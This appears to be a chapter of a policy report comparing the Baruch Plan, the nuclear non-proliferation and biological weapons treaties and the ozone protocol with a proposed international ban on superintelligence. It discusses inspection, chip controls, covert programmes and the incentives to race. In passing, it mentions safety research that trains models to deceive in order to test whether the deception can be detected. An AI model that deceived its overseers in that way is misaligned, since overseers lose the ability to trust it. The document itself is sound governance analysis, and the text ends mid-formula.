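The American plan came from five consultants to the State Department. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, and the best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered the obvious arrangement, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they comply. They concluded unanimously that it would fail.

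Their main reason was the rivalry between countries. As long as each country ran its own dangerous plants, it would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too, and they thought that no inspectors, however skilled, could cope with that. The suspicion was worse because a country making bombs and a country making electricity do nearly the same things. Both mine uranium, and a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, a bomb material. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owner of a lawful plant intended. A single plant for enriching uranium, which means concentrating the kind that a bomb needs, would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. Few good scientists would want a job that consisted of suspecting people. Those who took it would soon fall behind the experts they were watching, and they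 couldn't look for a machine based on a principle they had never heard of.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, the plants that turned them into bomb material, and all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for governing AI, that this kind of denaturing isn't technically possible, though experts believed it was at the time.

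Taking the dangerous plants out of national hands would remove the main cause of the rivalry and make inspection much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the uranium is for. Barnard and colleagues thought that under this rule the Authority would need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. To search anywhere else, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let the inspectors in. Yudkowsky and Soares think a joint project needs a ban elsewhere to give it time, whereas Barnard and colleagues wanted such a ban to end the rivalry between national programmes and to make any forbidden project easy to recognise.

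The Authority would also do the leading research itself, including research on bombs. This would attract better staff than police work could, and the same people could serve as inspectors, since they would know what a new route to the bomb might look like. Inspectors enforcing a complete halt on research would have more trouble recognizing new methods, because nobody would be allowed to develop them.

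Barnard and colleagues did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants, so they wanted to spread them over many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would then gain no lead over the others. (MAGIC, with its single guarded site, would lack this protection.) Barnard and colleagues estimated that such a government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give other governments time to respond. The plan needed only that much lead time, and was not meant to hold outsiders back for decades while somebody finished the safe work.

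### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his June 14 speech to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, kept the Authority and its research. But it added punishment for violations and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if none of its five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, objected. Baruch wanted to remove this veto in atomic matters, so that no great power could use it to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

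Removing the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. As Zaidi and Dafoe note, the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which the United States could make without a Security Council vote. But the demand gave the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse. It could expect to be outvoted in most UN bodies, and without the veto a majority could lawfully punish it.

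Baruch's order of steps was harder on the Soviet Union than the loss of the veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Long before that, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process if they disliked its progress.

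Barnard and colleagues had already proposed that order. They made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, set no date for the end of American bomb-making, and assured readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. The Soviet Union would therefore have had much the same objection to their gentler version.

### Who gives up what first

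Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic bombs, and within three months of the treaty taking effect they would destroy the ones they had, though only the United States had any. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two UN committees would then organise the exchange of scientific information and work out how to ensure compliance.

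In August Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past). The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had already listed weapons bans that failed. He said that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, yet all the major states kept researching these weapons. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to distract attention from inspection.

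Each side had proposed that the other take the first serious risk. Under Gromyko's convention, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way of knowing whether a Soviet programme was continuing. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory under Baruch's plan and the Americans had then backed out, the Americans would still have had their bombs and would have known where the Soviet mines were.

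The Soviet Union faced the greater risk, though. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and after destroying them it would still have had the people who knew how to make more, and probably the plants as well. It would therefore have lost its deterrent only for a while, whereas the Soviet Union could not have taken back what the surveyors had learned. Barnard and colleagues would also have let the American bomb plants keep running in the early stages, while the Authority was taking control of uranium. This arrangement would have hurt the Soviet programme much more, since it had yet to produce a bomb and needed the ore.

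The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but he kept both within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

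Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. In the last days of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included his proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan was never adopted. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948.

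### The choice facing the country that was behind

In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. He could continue it if he stayed outside the agreement, but joining would mean stopping it, and its chances of ever catching up would then depend on an agreement he didn't control.

Suppose the Soviet Union had joined and stopped work at the start of 1947, and the agreement had collapsed three years later. Its scientists were then two years and eight months from their first test. They would have resumed in January 1950 and tested a bomb around September 1952, three years late. The Americans would have shared some of their knowledge in the meantime, but the officials who forwarded the consultants' report thought that the first disclosures would save a rival a year at most. During those three years, the United States might have gone on making bombs. (Its actual stockpile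 passed 100 in 1949.)

In return, the Soviet Union would have shared in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which a country with its own reactors could develop anyway. It would also have gained some protection against an atomic attack, but only after the Americans gave up their bombs, which was the last step in the plan.

Baruch's proposed punishments did not change this choice, because they were for countries that broke "their solemn agreements", and a country that never signed would have broken none. He and Gromyko quarreled over the veto as it applied to cheating by members, but the more urgent danger was a great power that would not join. The Americans had no agreed way to stop such a country short of war, which few people wanted in 1946.

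The United States and its allies tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that a trust they had set up controlled 97% of the world's uranium output, as Zaidi and Dafoe report. He usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. An embargo on advanced chips would rely on the same kind of figure, and the parties' share of current output is a poor guide to what a determined government could find or produce for itself.

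The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a better forecast in 1944, warning that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But Groves controlled the secret information and could tell his critics that they didn't know the facts, and Truman believed him. This made a compromise less likely, because a government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to make concessions for an agreement now.

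### Whether either side meant to agree

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal. Baruch's motives are harder to judge. One view, which they attribute to the historian Shane Maddock, is that he designed his plan as propaganda. Another is that he and his advisers thought it was the most the United States could safely offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one. Truman seems to have been attracted to international control early in 1946, but he lost interest by the middle of the year as he came to distrust Soviet foreign policy.

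There is more agreement about Stalin. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but doesn't conclude that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so they had reason to criticise Baruch and offer a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up the American one. As a former Soviet diplomat, Gromyko had some interest in spreading the blame, but the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb supports his account. The November concession is weak evidence to the contrary, since the adviser behind it was worried mainly about how the Soviet position looked.

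Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. If they are right, a fairer order of steps would not have saved the plan in 1946. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Bad faith was not the only obstacle. Even if both governments had honestly wanted an agreement, the Soviets would still have had to open their territory while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would still have feared a secret Soviet programme.

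### How far the case applies to superintelligence

The consultants could build a monopoly around uranium because no other natural material sustains a chain reaction, and uranium had few other uses in 1946. They admitted that control would be vastly harder if somebody learned to get atomic energy from a common material such as clay. AI chips already have many lawful uses, so finding an unknown data centre is not a warning in itself, whereas finding an unknown uranium mine would have been. A way to train dangerous models on home computers would make control vastly harder, just as getting atomic energy from clay would have.

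The problem of who goes first should be easier with AI. Nobody has a superintelligence to give up, so two governments could stop on the same day without either keeping a finished weapon. But the country that was behind would still have to accept staying behind. Each would also have to let in the other's inspectors before it could be sure the other had stopped, which is a lot to ask given today's distrust between Washington and Beijing.

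The largest difference is that the world survived the Soviet bomb. The arms race that followed was extremely dangerous, with more than 10,000 warheads by 1959, but from Stalin's point of view, building the bomb was a success. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence would not expect to benefit from building it, so it would have no reason to stay outside the treaty.

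But a government that expects to control its superintelligence would see the choice much as Stalin saw his, with even more to gain, and would keep working. The other countries would then have to persuade it that the superintelligence could not be controlled, offer it something worth more than its own project, or be able to stop it, none of which the Americans could do in 1946.

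## The nuclear and biological weapons treaties

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for weaker controls than international ownership. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands and requires inspections of most of them. A few states never joined, and they built bombs. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost as many members but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years.

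### The nuclear bargain

The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire them and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from other members.

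By 2010 the treaty had 189 members, according to UNODA (2010), the UN's disarmament office, but India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined. Israel, which doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons, probably had its first by 1967, before the treaty existed. India exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, and Pakistan tested its own a few weeks later.

None of the three broke the NPT by doing this, because none had joined it. But Canada had supplied the reactor that produced India's plutonium, on the assurance that India would use it only for peaceful purposes, and Canada regarded the 1974 explosion as a breach. The explosion led the United States and Canada to threaten to withhold nuclear technology from countries that hadn't ratified the treaty. Until then, the United States hadn't wanted every country to ratify it. Henry Kissinger had secretly advised Japan not to, so that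 China would stay unsure of Japan's intentions, and he now reversed that advice.

The main exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on a list of goods that its members would sell only under inspection. This made building a bomb slower and more expensive for outsiders. But in 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt it. India can now buy foreign reactors and uranium for its civilian plants while keeping its weapons. A government deciding whether to stay outside an AI ban might conclude that the ban's members will eventually forgive it if it is useful enough to them.

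North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and later left. Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", as quoted by Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who helped negotiate the treaty. The member itself judges whether that has happened. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it just before the three months ran out. When it announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it didn't need to give notice again, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

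A country that leaves a treaty can keep whatever it lawfully built as a member. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, reactor fuel is usually 4 or 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so a country that has reached 4.5% has already done about 70% of the work of reaching 90%. Suppose an AI treaty likewise let members do 70% of the work of reaching the dangerous level, and all of that work would take one year at frontier pace. A member that left and worked at half that pace would finish in about seven months, compared with two years if the treaty had allowed none of the work.

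Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. After attacks on the country's nuclear sites, 130 lawmakers called for a legal process to withdraw, complaining that inspection had become "a tool for identifying and targeting" Iranian assets (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). A foreign ministry spokesman said in November 2026 that Iran was still a member and would meet its obligations while it remained one, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* in the Russian magazine Профиль. Whether or not the lawmakers' suspicion is correct, it matters for MIRI's draft agreement, which would both send in inspectors and permit attacks on data centres, because a government that fears an attack has a reason to keep inspectors out.

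### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought the parts from European firms, often legally, because export rules covered whole centrifuges better than their components. By the mid-1980s the country could make weapons-grade uranium.

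Khan and his partners later sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They offered Libya a complete enrichment plant and also supplied a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and traders in Dubai passed them on. In October 2003 American and British officials had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television two months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

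Pakistan was outside the treaty, but all three customers were members when they started buying, and so were Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Further signatures would have done little to stop this trade. It needed only one country outside the treaty with the knowledge, and a few member states that didn't look closely at what passed through their workshops and ports. In 2004 the Security Council tried to fix this with Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to control such exports, whether or not it has joined the NPT. Many governments have been slow to comply.

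Someone who bought a stolen AI model and had the chips to run it could use it the same day, which makes the history of nuclear smuggling less reassuring for an AI ban. Countries that bought centrifuge designs made slow progress. Libya had designs, parts and a foreign expert to call, yet it never had more than a few centrifuges working. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 and needed about twenty years to enrich uranium in any quantity.

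### Whether the treaty made the difference

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them today. Kaplow (2022), in *The Puzzle of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, contrasts this record with most people's early pessimism. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not be the reason, because the countries that joined may mostly have been those that didn't want a bomb.

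This selection problem is very hard to solve. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 13 statistical studies. Six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or build nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Even a strong relationship wouldn't show that membership was the cause. A government that never wanted a bomb looks the same in the data as one that reluctantly gave up its weapons plans in order to join, and both will say they never wanted one.

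The best attempt so far is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances at the time. They paired members with similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. Among countries at serious risk of pursuing them, the yearly chance was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside. The method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and governments hide their desire for nuclear weapons. CSIS reports that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

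Taken at face value, these numbers describe a very successful treaty that would still be too weak for superintelligence. Over twenty years, a country at risk would have a 75% chance of starting a weapons programme outside the treaty and a 20% chance inside. With ten such countries inside, the chance that none of them starts is

(1 − 0.0114)²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

This assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that the countries decide independently. A country that starts a programme also won't necessarily succeed. The other members of an AI ban would have to catch nearly every programme that began.

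The NPT's inspectors have a mixed record of detecting secret nuclear work. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* credits them with revealing much about such work in Iran and North Korea. But in 1991, after the Gulf War, the victors discovered that Iraq had a complete bomb design and 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a test. It had imported the uranium as fuel for research reactors, and the IAEA had been counting it regularly. Inspectors had until then mostly checked whether countries' declarations were correct, but afterwards they also began checking whether the declarations were complete. Since then, 133 countries have accepted an additional protocol with stricter rules. Even so, the agency largely missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007.

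Exposing a violation can also weaken a treaty. Kaplow (2014) argues that states whose restraint depends on the restraint of others watch for news of how well those others are complying. Catching a cheat therefore deters some governments and alarms others. The alarm probably does little harm if inspectors catch the cheat early and the other members respond.

Pressure from the superpowers also partly explains the treaty's success. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised the United States and the Soviet Union and pushed them to cooperate on the NPT. For the rest of the Cold War, each discouraged its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. MIRI hopes for something similar from the United States and China. The NPT outlived the Cold War, so it can't have depended on this pressure alone.

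The NPT has survived even though its members agree on little else. Their 2026 review conference failed, as the ones in 2015 and 2022 had, this time because of a deadlock over Iran, according to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. The treaty can work without new agreements because a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in 1970. An AI ban has to lower its limits as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit last updated in 2010, when an NPT review last succeeded, would now be about 43 million times too high.

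### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins for use as weapons. It allows them for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", which include vaccines, medical research and defence against germ attacks. Nearly 190 states have joined. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

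The Soviet Union helped write the Convention and was one of its three depositary governments, but at about the same time it expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially served medicine and agriculture. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons and tried to make germs that would resist antibiotics.

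The first strong sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists thought this plausible. An American team was not able to work in the city until the early 1990s. It found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

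By then insiders had revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the whole system. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain without a weapons programme, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Later that year Russia agreed to allow visits to more sites, but the arrangement collapsed before foreigners saw the main military laboratories.

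A programme with tens of thousands of employees ran for 14 years after the Convention took effect before a defector exposed it. A covert AI project inside the treaty zone that stayed hidden for that long could complete a year of frontier-pace work at just over 7% of frontier pace. By AI 2040's rule of thumb, it would need about 2.3 million hidden chips, which is more than the group's median estimate of what a country could hide. Chip counting should therefore make a project that large harder to hide, though a project that found better methods would need fewer chips.

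### Defensive research as cover

Biopreparat could pass as legitimate research because the Convention permits nearly everything a weapons scientist does. A laboratory has to grow a germ to develop a vaccine against it, and researchers release germs as a mist to test gas masks. Someone preparing for an antibiotic-resistant strain may want to make one first. Weapons work differs in its purpose and in the quantity produced, and a visitor can easily miss both.

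The lack of inspection also makes honest members look guilty. In 2001 journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, that a Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, and that the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that might defeat its vaccine. American officials said the work was defensive, and they were probably telling the truth. But a Soviet official could have said the same about Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, has said he believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991. His story is convenient for him, but it fits Kaplow's theory of how an uninspected ban would fail.

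In the 1990s governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies lobbied against this because they feared losing trade secrets (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001. AI companies could make the same objection to auditors who read their code.

A treaty zone that permits some AI research would have this problem too. Safety researchers already train models to deceive, to test whether the deception can be detected, and push models to their limits to learn what they could do in the wrong hands. An inspector might have trouble telling this work from forbidden development. Each laboratory allowed to do it is also one more that inspectors could misjudge. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose one laboratory is breaking the rules, and inspections flag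 90% of violators and mistakenly flag 2% of lawful laboratories.

| Lawful laboratories | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% |

If there are 500 lawful laboratories, a government caught cheating can truthfully say that most alarms turn out to be false, but it has very little excuse if there is only one. This favours a single joint laboratory over a general exemption for safety research. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted a similar advantage from a monopoly on uranium mining. But staff inside the joint laboratory could still pass off forbidden work as safety research, so auditors would need to understand the work well enough to object.

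### How far the analogy holds

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). These four failures have made nuclear war more likely, but humanity has survived them and the treaty is still in force. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single superintelligence would kill everyone. If they are right, a ban that stopped 186 of 190 countries from building one, but not the other four, would only delay human extinction.

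Hardware makes an AI ban easier to check than either treaty. A few germs in a vial can grow into tonnes, and the tanks they grow in look like those in a vaccine factory. Chips can't reproduce, they come from very few factories, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity.

Software is much harder to control than uranium. The IAEA compares how much uranium enters a plant with how much leaves, and investigates if some is missing. Nothing goes missing when someone copies a model, so inspectors would have to stop copies from leaving, as AI 2040 proposes to do by limiting outgoing data. A bomb's worth of stolen uranium also gives the thief only one bomb, whereas a stolen model can be copied for every holdout that wants it.

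### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards and check that governments enforced them. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, that would forbid its members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. The agreement would leave nearly all chips unrestricted, since the most advanced AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips.

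Belfield's proposal would let members go on training the most advanced models under supervision, so it isn't a ban on superintelligence. He would like the United States and its allies to do this training together. Non-members would lose access to chips and little else. He expects this to be enough because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile for long. A country that changed its mind could qualify later and start buying chips again.

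The offer resembles the NPT's help with peaceful nuclear energy, and it carries the same risk of diversion that Canada took when it supplied India's reactor. Belfield's proposal has a better safeguard than Canada had. The chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, so the exporters could disable them if a buyer diverted them, which is impossible with plutonium.

He also expects members to refuse chips to any state that set itself up as a "compute haven", an AI equivalent of a tax haven, because it would undercut their own rules. The Khan network is a reason to doubt that members would always notice such a state. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need fewer chips, but he thought smuggling was small and domestic chips were years or decades away. Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that smuggling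 into China is substantial.

China is the main difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would most likely begin with American allies and without China. China would then be the strongest outsider, with its own leading AI companies and a growing chip industry. Denying it chips would slow it down, but the agreement contains nothing else that would stop it, and China would have less reason to join each year as its own chips improved.

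## The Montreal Protocol and the incentive to stay outside

Belfield's chip agreement would use trade to persuade countries to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade in a similar way. It took effect with only some countries as members, and every country has since ratified it, according to Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, destroy ozone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that CFC emissions do the same damage wherever they occur. Each country could therefore save money by continuing to use CFCs while others protected the ozone layer, which economists call free riding.

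### How the ozone treaty grew

Governments adopted the treaty in Montreal on September 16, 1987. According to *Article 16*, published by the UN Environment Programme, it would take effect on January 1, 1989, if by then at least eleven members had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The second condition mattered more, because eleven small countries could have done little for the ozone layer. The treaty met both conditions and took effect on time.

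The 1987 Montreal Protocol, as later amended, required its parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. It also required parties to list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-parties. The treaty further discouraged exports by changing how it calculated each party's consumption, which it limits and defines as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to a non-party had a consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80.

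A country that had not joined the protocol could avoid the trade bans by obeying the limits and reporting its data, if the parties agreed that it had complied. What a country did therefore mattered more than whether it had signed.

Poorer countries got more time and money. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay the first cuts by ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed that richer members would pay into a fund to cover these countries' extra costs of compliance. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and either could have become a huge producer outside the treaty. The OECD counted 163 ratifications in the late 1990s, and membership became universal in 2009.

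### Why trade made joining worthwhile

The economist Scott Barrett has the best-known explanation for this growth. In most environmental treaties, a country gains by letting others do the work, however many join. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that trade sanctions can change this, because if members refuse to trade with outsiders, each country wants to join once enough others have.

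Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model this as a tipping point. In a simplified version, there are N identical countries, and each saves F by ignoring the treaty. Members and non-members don't trade with each other, and a country loses t for every trading partner it gives up. If k other countries have joined, a newcomer gains trade with those k and loses it with the remaining N − 1 − k. Joining pays if

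(2k − N + 1) × t > F

With 101 countries, F = 20 and t = 1, a country does better inside the treaty once more than 60 others are members. With fewer than 60, it does better outside, and the treaty can collapse as members leave. If F were 120, a country would do better outside even if all 100 others were members.

A minimum participation rule helps countries get past the tipping point, because nobody has to give up trade until enough others have committed. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a similar arrangement in the laboratory. Groups that needed a majority to agree before linking trade to the treaty tried it less often than groups in which any one player could do so, but they were more likely to succeed when they tried, and they did better overall.

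There is some evidence that membership did spread in this way. Wagner (2016) used countries' ratification dates to estimate how they influenced each other. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members caused others to join, because of the trade restrictions. But countries also had other reasons to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, acknowledges that conditions were unusually favourable: every country stood to suffer from ozone loss, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were the best placed to sell the replacements.

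The threat to restrict trade also had to be believable. Countries that refuse to trade usually hurt themselves as well as the target. CFCs were an exception, because without a trade ban, production would have moved to non-parties, taking business from the members and undoing their cuts in CFCs. This gave the members a reason to carry out the threat, but Barrett reports that they never had to. When Russia threatened to break the rules, an implied threat to restrict its trade was enough.

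He adds that the threat needed to be fair and that the fund helped make it so, because poor countries could hardly complain of being punished for staying out when others had offered to pay their costs. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion. Threats also work less well if the target can retaliate, because both sides then lose trade and the members may give up first. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) found in simulations that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

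An AI ban would meet some of these conditions. Parties that refused to import AI services from outsiders would protect their own companies from cheaper competition, so they would probably keep refusing. A chip embargo is harder to sustain, because the seller loses money on every chip it doesn't sell. Customs officers also can't tell whether a foreign company used a forbidden AI to design a drug or an engine. The ozone negotiators faced the same difficulty with goods made using CFCs but not containing any, and they dropped that part of the ban as unworkable.

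### Cheating inside a universal treaty

Cheating continued after every country had joined the protocol. Countries had reported no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, since 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling more slowly since about 2012, which suggested that someone was making it again. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40 to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after 2018, so the illegal production had lasted roughly six years.

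Air samples from island stations in South Korea and Japan revealed it. The stations measure tiny traces of gas, and scientists use weather models to work out where the air came from and which emissions would best explain the readings. The method can identify a region more easily than a factory, and its margins of error are wide. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* applied this method to another ozone-destroying chemical, using the South Korean station at Gosan. Eastern China seemed to account for about a third of the global increase, but its true share could have been anywhere from none to all of it. Gosan also detects little of what western China emits.

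*CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022 and exploration of potential new sources* describes two stations in Zhejiang province whose location made them more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from the surrounding provinces. But both were in China, and a government that wanted to hide a violation might not allow such stations.

Atmospheric measurements would have revealed a non-party's emissions in the same way, because the gas spreads around the world and lasts for decades. A training run leaves no such trace, so scientists abroad would have nothing to measure, however long a covert AI project continued.

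### What different outsiders want

Three kinds of state might stay outside an AI ban, and trade measures would affect each differently. A free rider builds no advanced AI but wants to avoid the burdens of membership. A host earns money from foreign laboratories doing work that is illegal in their home countries. A racer wants superintelligence for itself.

Trade measures should work well on free riders, because they save little by staying outside and could lose valuable trade. The MIRI draft would also offer them help with costs and access to supervised chips. A free rider that opens its data centres to inspectors and obeys the limits does almost no harm, so the ban could exempt it from the trade measures, as the ozone treaty does for countries that comply without joining. Punishing it just for not signing would waste effort and could make the ban look unfair.

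A country that hosts offshored laboratories is a harder case. Suppose it earns $2 billion a year from them and would lose $5 billion in trade if it kept them. It would then be better off closing them, as long as the treaty parties know what the laboratories are doing and impose the penalty. The calculation changes if the customer is the government of a country racing to build superintelligence, which might pay the host $6 billion for a hidden site. The laboratories' owners may also press the host to keep them. MIRI points out that companies outside the coalition would collect the profits from approaching superintelligence but wouldn't pay for the damage if it killed everyone.

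Many countries could be hosts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes were probably far from the frontier, but a country with a small programme already has people who could staff a larger one.

Trade measures work against a country racing to build superintelligence mainly by denying it chips. They can also make its people poorer, but a government that expects enormous power from superintelligence may accept years of sanctions, as North Korea has for much less.

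### When racing pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty would have to be. Let V be the value a government puts on a superintelligence it controls, and D its loss if the project ends in catastrophe. Let q be the probability, as the government sees it, that success would be catastrophic. Let s be the chance that the project succeeds at all, and C the penalty for trying. Racing pays if

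s × [(1 − q)V − qD] > C

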